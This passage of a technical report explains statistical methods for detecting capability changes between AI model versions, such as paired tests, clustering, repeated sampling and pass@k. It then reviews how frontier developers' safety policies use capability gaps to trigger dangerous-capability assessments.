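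Wang is less worried and treats more than 100 items as enough for the normal approximation, with serious errors only for very small p-values. Many tests of AI agents are about that size or smaller. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, has fewer than 100 items. The exact binomial test is valid for any number of items, but with few items it can still miss real differences. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Sarun Kumar (2026) compared two models on 156 customer messages, and the difference between their scores of 85% and 79% was not significant (p = 0.134).

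Wang also points out that nobody would object to a sample of one when a model solves an important open problem. A single discordant item cannot be significant under McNemar's test, because the null hypothesis is that either version was equally likely to be the one that succeeded. Evaluators often know that this hypothesis is false. If no earlier model has come close to completing a certain attack on a network, one success deserves investigation whatever the p-value.

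### Items that come in groups

McNemar's test counts every discordant item as a separate toss of the coin. This is wrong if the items come in groups, such as several questions about one laboratory procedure, and a version that has learned the procedure gains them all together. Miller's clustered version of the paired standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum of D² over all groups),

where D is the total, over the items in one group, of each item's difference minus the average difference. When differences within a group point the same way, they add up before the squaring and increase the standard error. When they are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

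Suppose the 500 items form 100 groups of five, and the new version gains ten whole groups and loses six. It still gains 50 items and loses 30, so McNemar's test still gives z = 2.24. But the items in each group changed together, so there are in effect only 16 independent changes. The clustered standard error is therefore 4.0 points instead of 1.8, and z falls to 1.0.

The effect of grouping varies between tests. For single scores, Miller found that correcting for grouping nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test. The effect may be smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is equally hard for both versions. Grouping then matters only to the extent that the gains and losses themselves come in groups.

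The correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the sets used 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they used ten templates with ten variants each. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates should have produced intervals containing the true score 95% of the time, but with ten templates they contained it only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one, because there was nothing to resample.

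Qiu's remedy is to use earlier results to estimate ρ, the correlation between items in the same group. The analyst then multiplies the simple standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per group. On the most concentrated sets, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy scores. Because Qiu studied single scores, a developer comparing versions would instead need the correlation between differences, which it could estimate from pairs of its own earlier releases.

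### Testing whether a model has got worse

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, developed their version of McNemar's test for the opposite of a capability jump. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, and want to know whether it has lost accuracy. The researchers apply the exact one-sided test with losses in place of gains. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then repeated the test after various changes:

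| Change to the model | Drop in score (points) | Items that changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same model run again) | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8-bit compression (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |

Even the unchanged model gave different results on 1.3% of the items, although it always picked its most probable next word. Small rounding errors in the hardware were enough to alter some answers. The two 8-bit variants changed the results on about the same number of items. In one, the gains and losses balanced, but the other had roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, a drop of 0.79 points. The paired standard error for that drop was 0.19 points, whereas an unpaired one would have been about 0.44, too large for the drop to be significant at the usual two-sided level.

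Kübler and colleagues say that their approach can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence comes from a single compressed variant of Llama 3.3 70B. Their three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 for that variant. They flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, which could in theory raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

They also propose saving money by removing items that are unlikely to change. When they ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, about 5,600 of the 12,032 items came out the same every time. The remaining items still included 86% and 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This method is risky for a developer looking for a capability jump, because it removes the items that the old version fails every time, where a much more capable successor would show its gains.

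### Combining several benchmarks

A developer that runs ten benchmarks and tests each at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Averaging the ten scores doesn't solve this because, as Wang points out, directly averaging a 10,000-item test with a 100-item one would probably give a noisier result than using the large test alone.

Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining results from several benchmarks into a single p-value. The *pooled test* adds up the gains and losses from all the benchmarks as if they came from one long test. It is the most sensitive when a change affects every benchmark, but large benchmarks can hide a change confined to a small one. The *max drop test* takes the benchmark with the most extreme z, then simulates coin tosses on all the benchmarks to see how often chance alone would produce a z that extreme. It suits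 a change that affects a single benchmark. *Fisher's method*, a compromise between the two, adds up −2 ln(p) over the benchmarks and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

For another compressed variant of the 8B model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the max drop test and Fisher's method gave 0.014 and 0.013. A drop concentrated in one benchmark would produce this pattern. Pooling could also hide a large gain in one subject. If a developer has trained a new version heavily on biology, an improvement on the biology items could be missed when they are pooled with thousands on law and history. The developer would do better to name the biology test as the primary test in advance.

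Wang prefers to combine the z-scores themselves:

z = (sum of w × z over the benchmarks)/√(sum of w²),

where each weight w reflects how much a benchmark matters, with equal weights as the default. Three benchmarks with z-scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 are each short of significance, but together they give 2.4. All these methods assume that the benchmarks are independent of one another, and none allows for repeating the whole exercise at every release.

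### Gains and losses under a flat score

If a new version corrects 100 of the old version's errors but makes 100 new ones, McNemar's z is zero, because the test can only detect a difference between those two counts.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) reported that most methods of compressing a model changed its total score by no more than 2 points, but changed at least 5% of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and in one case 13.6%. Gains and losses roughly balanced, which puzzled the researchers. They expected more losses than gains, because on a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has only a one in three chance of becoming right.

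Later work has found the same turnover between successive releases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied lost items, which they call *negative flips*, in small open models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded search results better overall than version 3.1, but misgraded 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had got right.

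Some of this turnover is only random variation in a model's answers. To separate real changes from this noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested old and new versions of Llama and Qwen on 2,000 items, ten times each. The new Llama model did reliably better on 11.0% of items and reliably worse on 10.3%. For Qwen, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did the same for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 900 items and 50 answers per item from each model. They counted an item as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. All three upgrades brought gains on some items and losses on others in all three benchmarks. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Sol scored 2.0 points below GPT-5.4, yet 10.7% of the items reliably improved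 and 13.3% got worse. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent results, so the share of items that change is probably lower on most tests.

In a safety assessment, gains on some items matter even if losses on others cancel them out in the total. A version that can newly answer questions about planning a difficult synthesis is more dangerous even if it now misses as many questions about botany. A developer that finds no significant difference in the total should therefore also look at which items changed, preferably by subject. The subjects should be chosen beforehand, since anyone who searches a long list of changed items will find some pattern by chance. Running the old version twice shows how many items change without any update. If that version scores 60% and samples its answers, the two runs would disagree on about 24% of the items under Wang's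 Beta model.

With one answer per item, many discordant items are weak evidence of a difference between the versions. Xu and Wu randomly picked one of the 50 answers each model gave to each item. Across their nine comparisons, 396 results changed, but only 207 of these changes were on items that had reliably changed in the same direction.

Answer noise can also distort the total. In these single answers, GPT-5.5 gained 42 of the 300 IFBench items over GPT-5.4 and lost 19, an improvement of 7.7 points. Sol then gained 25 over GPT-5.5 and lost 47, a fall of 7.3 points. Both changes are significant by McNemar's test (z = 2.9 and −2.6). Over all 50 answers, however, the improvement was only 1.9 points and the fall 3.9. GPT-5.5's single answers happened to score above its average, and because both comparisons used them, they exaggerated both the rise and the fall.

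## Repeated answers, shared random numbers and averaged checkpoints

Pairing does not reduce the random variation in each version's answers, so once two versions have answered the same items, this variation is usually the larger source of error. Wang found this across his tests when models ran at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, a normal range for everyday use.

Luck strongly affects the scores of AI agents, which take many steps to complete a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of four set-ups. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between two such runs would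 have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. At that score, Wang's rule of thumb also gives 2.1 points for the total standard error of a paired comparison, so question noise would add little. A developer that ran each version once and saw a gain of three points could not rule out luck as the cause.

Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

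### Averaging several answers per item

If each version answers every item K times and the analyst averages the results, the answer-noise part of the variance shrinks by a factor of K:

SE² = [Var(x_A − x_B) + (answer-noise variance of A + answer-noise variance of B)/K]/n.

The first term is the question noise that remains after pairing, and the variance cannot fall below it however many answers are sampled per item. Miller calculates the effect of repeated answers for a single version whose item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per item, two reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

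Averaging repeated answers helps more in a paired comparison because the floor on the standard error is lower. In the 500-item example, a version that gained 69 items and lost 49 had a four-point lead with a standard error of 2.2 points, just short of significance. If the remaining question noise has half the standard deviation of the answer noise, five answers per item would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, and twenty would reduce it to 1.1. With five answers, the lead would be about three standard errors if it stayed at four points.

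Wang shows the combined effect for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

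(The 12 points in the first row would be 11 without rounding.) Pairing or averaging alone helps by about a third, because each reduces only one of the two kinds of noise. Using both makes the comparison three to six times as sensitive.

The analyst must average the answers to each item before calculating the standard error across items. Miller warns against pooling all the answers, since ten answers to each of 500 items are not 5,000 independent results. New items would reduce both kinds of noise, so they are better than repeated answers at the same cost. But specialists have to write and check new questions about dangerous biology, while a repeated answer takes only computing time.

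A developer may also want to know how much question noise is left, because this determines whether further averaging is worthwhile. Averaging each version's answers to each item and measuring how much the differences vary between items gives too high an estimate when there are few answers per item, because the averages still contain some luck. Two versions with the same true mean on every item would still have different averages on many items after five answers each, so the analyst would find question noise where there was none. Adding items would not remove this bias, because it affects every item.

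Wang's *small-K correction* uses the variation among a version's answers to the same item to estimate how much luck remains in their average, then subtracts that amount. He tested it on MATH500 by drawing five answers per item from the roughly 1,000 he had. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled items. Analysts need the correction only to separate the two kinds of noise. The standard error of the comparison should include the remaining luck, and the ordinary paired formula already includes it when applied to the item averages.

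Averaging can also make trivial differences statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that answer every question correctly 60% and 61% of the time. With enough answers, the difference becomes statistically significant, even if one percentage point matters little in practice.

### Using probabilities instead of answers

On a multiple-choice test, a developer can eliminate answer noise if the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model calculates a probability for each candidate word before picking one, and Miller suggests using the probability of the correct option as the score. A version that gives the right letter a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7, the same average that endless repetition would produce. This doesn't work when a model reasons in text first, because the reasoning varies between attempts and changes the probabilities of the final answer.

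A related measure for longer answers is *bits per byte*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary scoring on 30 benchmarks. The paper judged both scoring methods by their *signal-to-noise ratio*, the spread of scores between models divided by the variation between the last checkpoints of one training run. For models with one billion parameters, bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH, both mathematics tests.

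The improvement was very large on tasks that small models cannot yet do. A developer might likewise use the measure to see progress on dangerous tasks that both versions still fail. This evidence is indirect, because a version can become more likely to produce the reference text without being able to solve the task, and a capable version may tend to produce a different correct solution.

### Why a lower temperature is a poor substitute

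Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, and at zero it should always pick the most probable word. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. Suppose a version's chances of being right on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it gets an item right every time if its chance was above one half, and wrong every time otherwise. The answer noise disappears, but the variance of the item means rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single answer before the change. Averaging repeated answers could have reduced the original answer noise, but it can't reduce this added variance between items. Wang's CRUXEval results, in which a lower temperature left the total noise about the same, fit this pattern.

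Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer in Miller's example are spread between one third and 1, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared Qwen3-32B with DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tuned version of it, which resembles testing an update. At the temperatures their developers recommend, the fine-tuned version led by 10.5 points in one set-up (34.4% against 23.9%). At temperature zero it trailed by 3.1 points (19.2% against 22.3%), so a developer that had tested both models at zero would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model worse. Temperature zero also didn't make the runs repeatable. Scores varied between runs at least as much as at the recommended temperatures, because of rounding errors, the way servers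 batch requests, and variation in the test environment.

### Giving both versions the same random numbers

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* describes how to sample from both versions using the same random numbers, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate word's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. Given the same random numbers, two versions will pick the same word if their probabilities are identical, and usually will if their probabilities are close.

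Each version still gives every answer as often as before when the two share random numbers, so the expected gap between their scores stays the same. Sharing changes the covariance of their answer noise, which is zero when they answer independently. If the covariance becomes positive, the variance of the score difference falls by twice the covariance.

An old version might answer a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, and the new version 65%. If they answer independently, exactly one of them is right in 47% of trials, with only the old version right in 21% and only the new version right in 26%. If they share random numbers, exactly one is right in only 5% of trials, and it is always the new version. The expected gap is five percentage points either way, but detecting it takes far fewer trials with shared random numbers.

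Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that the method reduces variance for two-option questions, and for other one-word answers if the models are similar enough. When they compared Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer-science questions from MMLU, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models they tested.

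The method saved essentially no samples for very different models. Among the 28 pairs of eight Qwen models, it saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on the computer-science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. The Llama and Qwen results show that fixing the random seed can help when comparing different models, although Wang calls it brittle and writes that it works only for exactly the same model. Even within one family, however, a saving is far from assured.

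Long answers make shared random numbers less useful, because once two versions have chosen different words, the same numbers act on different sentences. Simulations can have a similar problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes how one extra infection in a simulated epidemic can leave later events with different random numbers from those in the comparison run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs of the same agent diverge early, so sharing random numbers probably helps little with long agent tasks.

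Sharing random numbers between versions should do little harm to a comparison of average scores. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, found that runs with shared seeds were as precise as independent runs when their outcomes were uncorrelated, and more precise when the correlation was positive. The tester needs access to the models' word probabilities, and the versions must normally share a token vocabulary.

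Sharing random numbers is less neutral when a judge picks the better of two answers, because it changes how often each version wins. In a ranking of six models, Llama 8B and an 8-bit compressed copy tied for first place when answers were generated independently, but the original was alone in first place when the models shared random numbers.

### Noise between checkpoints

A version's score also depends on when its training stopped. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters through training on Japanese, English and computer code. Scores rose overall but fluctuated between neighboring checkpoints until the end of training. The models kept switching between right and wrong answers on many individual items, and larger models were no steadier. The 13-billion-parameter model's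 multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over the last fifth of its checkpoints.

Averaging over checkpoints reduces this variation along with answer noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised the paired gap from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The formula for repeated answers predicts about 3.6, since the question noise was about a sixth of the answer noise. A developer that has already tested the checkpoints to draw a training curve gets this improvement without running more tests. Because the curves contain no question noise, a clear gap between two of them is good evidence only where answer noise is larger than question noise.

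Developers often train small models on different datasets and use the models' ranking to choose the data for a large model. Heineman and colleagues found that, with scores from the final checkpoints alone, the small models' average over 30 tasks ranked a pair of datasets correctly 68.9% of the time. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised this to 71.3%.

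They also trained twenty models with one billion parameters, varying only the starting weights in ten of them and only the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks where these models differed most were largely those where the final checkpoints of a single run also varied most. A developer can therefore use the variation between checkpoints as an indication of how differently a version might have turned out if trained again, without spending the compute to retrain it.

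Whether such differences count as noise depends on the decision. A developer choosing between training methods wants to average them out across checkpoints. But a misuser will use the released model, with whatever abilities its final checkpoint happens to have. For a safety decision, the developer should test the checkpoint it plans to release and average its scores over repeated answers.

Some developers merge checkpoints into a new model by averaging their weights. Nishida and colleagues found that this made the 13-billion-parameter model's scores steadier and slightly higher. According to *MaP* (2025), merging N checkpoints divides the variance of the noise in the weights by N if that noise is roughly independent between checkpoints. If the developer releases the merged model, that is the one to test.

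### Choosing more informative items

Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 made a better test than the full set, improving the accuracy of choices between pairs of models by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, go further and choose items separately for each model, as some school examinations do for each pupil. They first use the results of 102 earlier models to estimate two properties of every item: its difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model of ability θ solves the item with probability

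P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused item with the largest value of a²P(1 − P), which measures how informative the answer will be about θ. This is usually a high-discrimination item that the model has about an even chance of solving.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks and six models in training, with 61 to 94 checkpoints per model. They measured how much each training curve zigzagged relative to its overall rise. With 50 random items per benchmark the figure was 19.1, and with 50 chosen items it was 6.5. Ten chosen items gave 10.7, about as steady as 500 random ones at 10.2. The improvement came from the choice of items, since estimating ability from 500 random items gave 10.9, no better than ordinary accuracy. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection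 rule to safety benchmarks.

This approach is poorly suited to detecting a capability jump. If the two versions receive different items, the analyst cannot compare them item by item and must rely on the estimated difficulties. Those estimates are weakest where a jump would appear. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, items that no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method cannot distinguish hard from very hard. A new version that outperforms all earlier models soon reaches those items. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly. A developer can also keep a fixed set of very hard items and give it to both versions.

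Wang objects more generally that when answers vary a lot, a small number of items cannot give a reliable result, and an item may look uninformative only because the models happened to do badly on it. He would reduce answer noise before selecting items.

### When the average rises but the best attempt does not

Repeated answers also show how often a version succeeds when it has several tries, and this rate can change differently from average accuracy. Wang gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90% of the time. If each answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, a method called *majority voting*, both score 100% despite the 30-point difference in their average accuracy.

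Allowing repeated attempts can even reverse the order of two versions. Suppose an old version has a 10% chance of solving each item, while a new one always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, the new version averages 50% and the old one 10%. But if the user can check each answer and try again, the old version eventually solves every item, needing 44 attempts for a 99% chance on any one of them, while the new version never solves more than half. The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An item with success probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k.

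Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, can produce a milder form of this reversal. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained a small Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on MATH500, with 256 answers per problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but the share of problems solved at least once did not improve. The trained model never solved 16.7% of the problems the original model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. The researchers explain that, on very hard problems, all the answers in a training batch are usually wrong, so the model learns nothing from them. Its updates come from easier problems and can make correct solutions to the hard ones even rarer.

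Other studies report similar results. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that a trained model's lead in recalling facts narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B's average rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, although that fall would be a single problem on a 30-problem test.

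The pattern does not always hold. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a seven-billion-parameter model by about 10% at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both the average and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but it lowered pass@32 while raising the average when applied after fine-tuning on worked examples. A developer therefore has to measure both the average and pass@k for its own versions.

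For a dangerous capability, the right measure depends on whether a misuser can recognize a success and tolerate failures. Someone trying to break into a program can test each suggested attack on a private copy and discard those that fail, so pass@k is the better guide. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not discover a mistake until weeks of work have failed. Average accuracy then matters more, or majority voting if the misuser can compare the answers. The average also matters when a failed attempt would alert a network's defenders. Even where checking is easy, a higher success rate reduces the work of misuse, since raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the expected number of attempts from 100 to 10.

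A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the set-up where DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

A developer can calculate all these figures from one set of repeated answers and compare them with the same paired method. If a version solves an item in c of m attempts, the item's estimated pass@k is

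1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, give a pass@5 of 0.78. The developer then subtracts the old version's figure from the new one's on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference as before.

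## Safety rules triggered by the gap from an earlier model

A developer that has measured the gap between two versions needs a rule for how to respond to it. Several developers test in two stages. They frequently run mostly automated tests that need few resources, and start a resource-intensive assessment only if the results warrant one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and includes examples. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during a model's initial training, again before release, and at least every six months, and does a deeper assessment of any model that shows frontier capabilities. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, begins with public and in-house benchmarks and moves on to in-depth evaluations if these can't rule out a hazardous capability.

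The screening stage can use a fixed score as its trigger. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose 50% on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench as the point at which it would adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests. A fixed score is simple, but once a model has passed it, the developer can't use it to decide when to test again. A relative trigger can be used repeatedly because it is based on the gap from a model that has already had the full assessment, and each new assessment resets it. The developer must then decide which model is the reference, how to measure the gap, how large a gap matters, and who makes the decision.

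### Anthropic's 2025 rule, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the "notably more capable" rule that the company applied to Claude Opus 4.1. Under the policy, the less intensive stage was a preliminary assessment and the more intensive stage was a comprehensive assessment.

The reference model was the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, which was not necessarily the strongest model. If Anthropic had most recently assessed a small model, the rule would have compared the next release with the small one, even if an older, larger model was closer to that release in capability.

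A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was a gain on automated tests in risk-relevant domains equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. The second was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The calendar condition therefore required no test, and it could apply to existing models as well as new ones, since better prompts and tools might get more out of an unchanged model. Opus 4.1 came out about three months after the full assessment of Opus 4, so the calendar condition did not yet apply and the decision depended on the tests.

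The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition held. Under the rule, the officer could not waive an assessment that either condition required, but the officer and the chief executive decided what any ambiguous wording meant.

For a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary". A preliminary test that understated the gap could therefore stop further testing, and the rule provides no way to catch the mistake until the six months are up.

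For a model above the standard, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment and reach a decision within about a month. It had to work out the most likely routes to serious misuse and find strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them. Its testers used versions without safety training and tried to get as much from the model as a realistic attacker could. They also informally forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that it was, the company would treat the model as having crossed them.

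The burden of proof therefore differed between the stages. A model needed no further testing after the preliminary assessment unless the results showed a large gap. In the comprehensive assessment, the company had to show that the model was far enough from danger.

Under the policy, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as 1x or more of the first model's effective compute. It would pause training any model that reached that level until the security was ready.

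### Effective compute as a measure of the gap

*Effective compute* counts training computation and algorithmic improvement together. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. If a better training method gives a new model scores that the old method would have needed four times the computation to reach, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer used no more chips. The equivalent gain in test points depends on the test.

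Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, used the same term for a metric that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute using scaling laws, the equations that relate these quantities to a model's performance. It roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by dataset size, so if a developer enlarged both in equal proportion, one would expect the model to grow by the square root of six, which is close to the upper figure.

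Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. The choice of weights could decide the result, because if code dominated the mix, a version that was much better at biology but unchanged at coding would show only a small rise.

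The definition also fits some updates less well, because it refers to the performance of a pretrained model, and many new versions differ from their predecessors mainly in fine-tuning. A developer could run the same tests on a fine-tuned version and express its gain as an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. Anthropic's calendar condition suggests that the company did not yet trust such a conversion. Counting months is easy, but it treats six months of minor adjustments the same as six months of breakthroughs.

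Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic estimated the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Each year, training compute for leading models grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold gain, and improvements after pretraining contributed another 3-fold, though the last figure was an informal estimate. Without the improvements after pretraining, effective compute grew about 11.8-fold a year, so a fourfold increase took a little under seven months and a sixfold increase nearly nine. At that pace, Anthropic's two conditions would have been met at about the same time. A developer making faster progress would have met the compute condition first.

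### Why the interval needs a safety buffer

A developer that tests at intervals needs to know that a model it has cleared will not become dangerous before the next test. It therefore sets the alert level for its tests below the capability threshold, and the distance between the two levels is the *safety buffer*.

Suppose that models reach the threshold at an effective compute of T, that the alarm sounds at T/b, and that the developer tests again whenever effective compute has grown by a factor of k. A model that falls just short of the alarm at one test can then reach almost

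k × T/b

before the next. This is below T only if the buffer b is at least as large as the interval k.

Google DeepMind built its 2024 framework on this relation. It aimed to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned "early warning evaluations" that would set off an alarm when a model passed them. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before coming within 6x or three months of a critical level. Because the testing interval equaled this buffer, a model could have reached the critical level before a late test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted a similar interval. According to METR, it planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, with the amount of computing as one indicator.

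Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also had a 6x buffer. With an interval of 4x, a model that just missed the alarm could get at most two thirds of the way to T before the next test, but fine-tuning between tests uses up some of the remaining room. By Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold progress a year, three months of fine-tuning improvements amount to a factor of 1.3, and six months to a factor of 1.7. A fourfold gain combined with three months of fine-tuning makes 5.3x, which is within the 6x buffer, but six months makes it 6.9x, which exceeds the buffer. Anthropic's October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer.

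Measurement error also reduces the buffer. If the preliminary tests can measure a gain only to within a factor of 1.5, a model that measures just under 4x may really be at 6x. A paired comparison with repeated answers reduces the error in the measured gap, so the developer can keep a smaller buffer, or wait longer between assessments, with the same protection.

Paired comparisons do not help locate T, however. To place an alarm 6x below a threshold, the developer must predict, before any dangerous model exists, how a model with one sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score. Version 2.2 relied on informal forecasts for this. It also let the Responsible Scaling Officer shorten the interval for a model just below a threshold by limiting further training to less than the default 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready.

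### How judgement replaced the numbers

In the changelog for the October 2024 revision, Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thoroughness and better methods. It dropped the 6x buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It added that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced.

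These changes drew on experience. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the times it fell short of the letter of the policy in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which it said allowed better elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the 6x buffer, so the company relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

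The fourfold margin lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, relies mainly on scheduled Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, if Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks.

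The policy does not define "significantly more capable". Anthropic defines "highly capable", but that term refers to a fixed threshold for the automation of AI research and does not specify how large a gap between models must be. A second trigger covers models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research "that significantly exceed" those of all the models it has publicly analysed. This trigger depends on relative risk, so a score difference is only part of the evidence for it.

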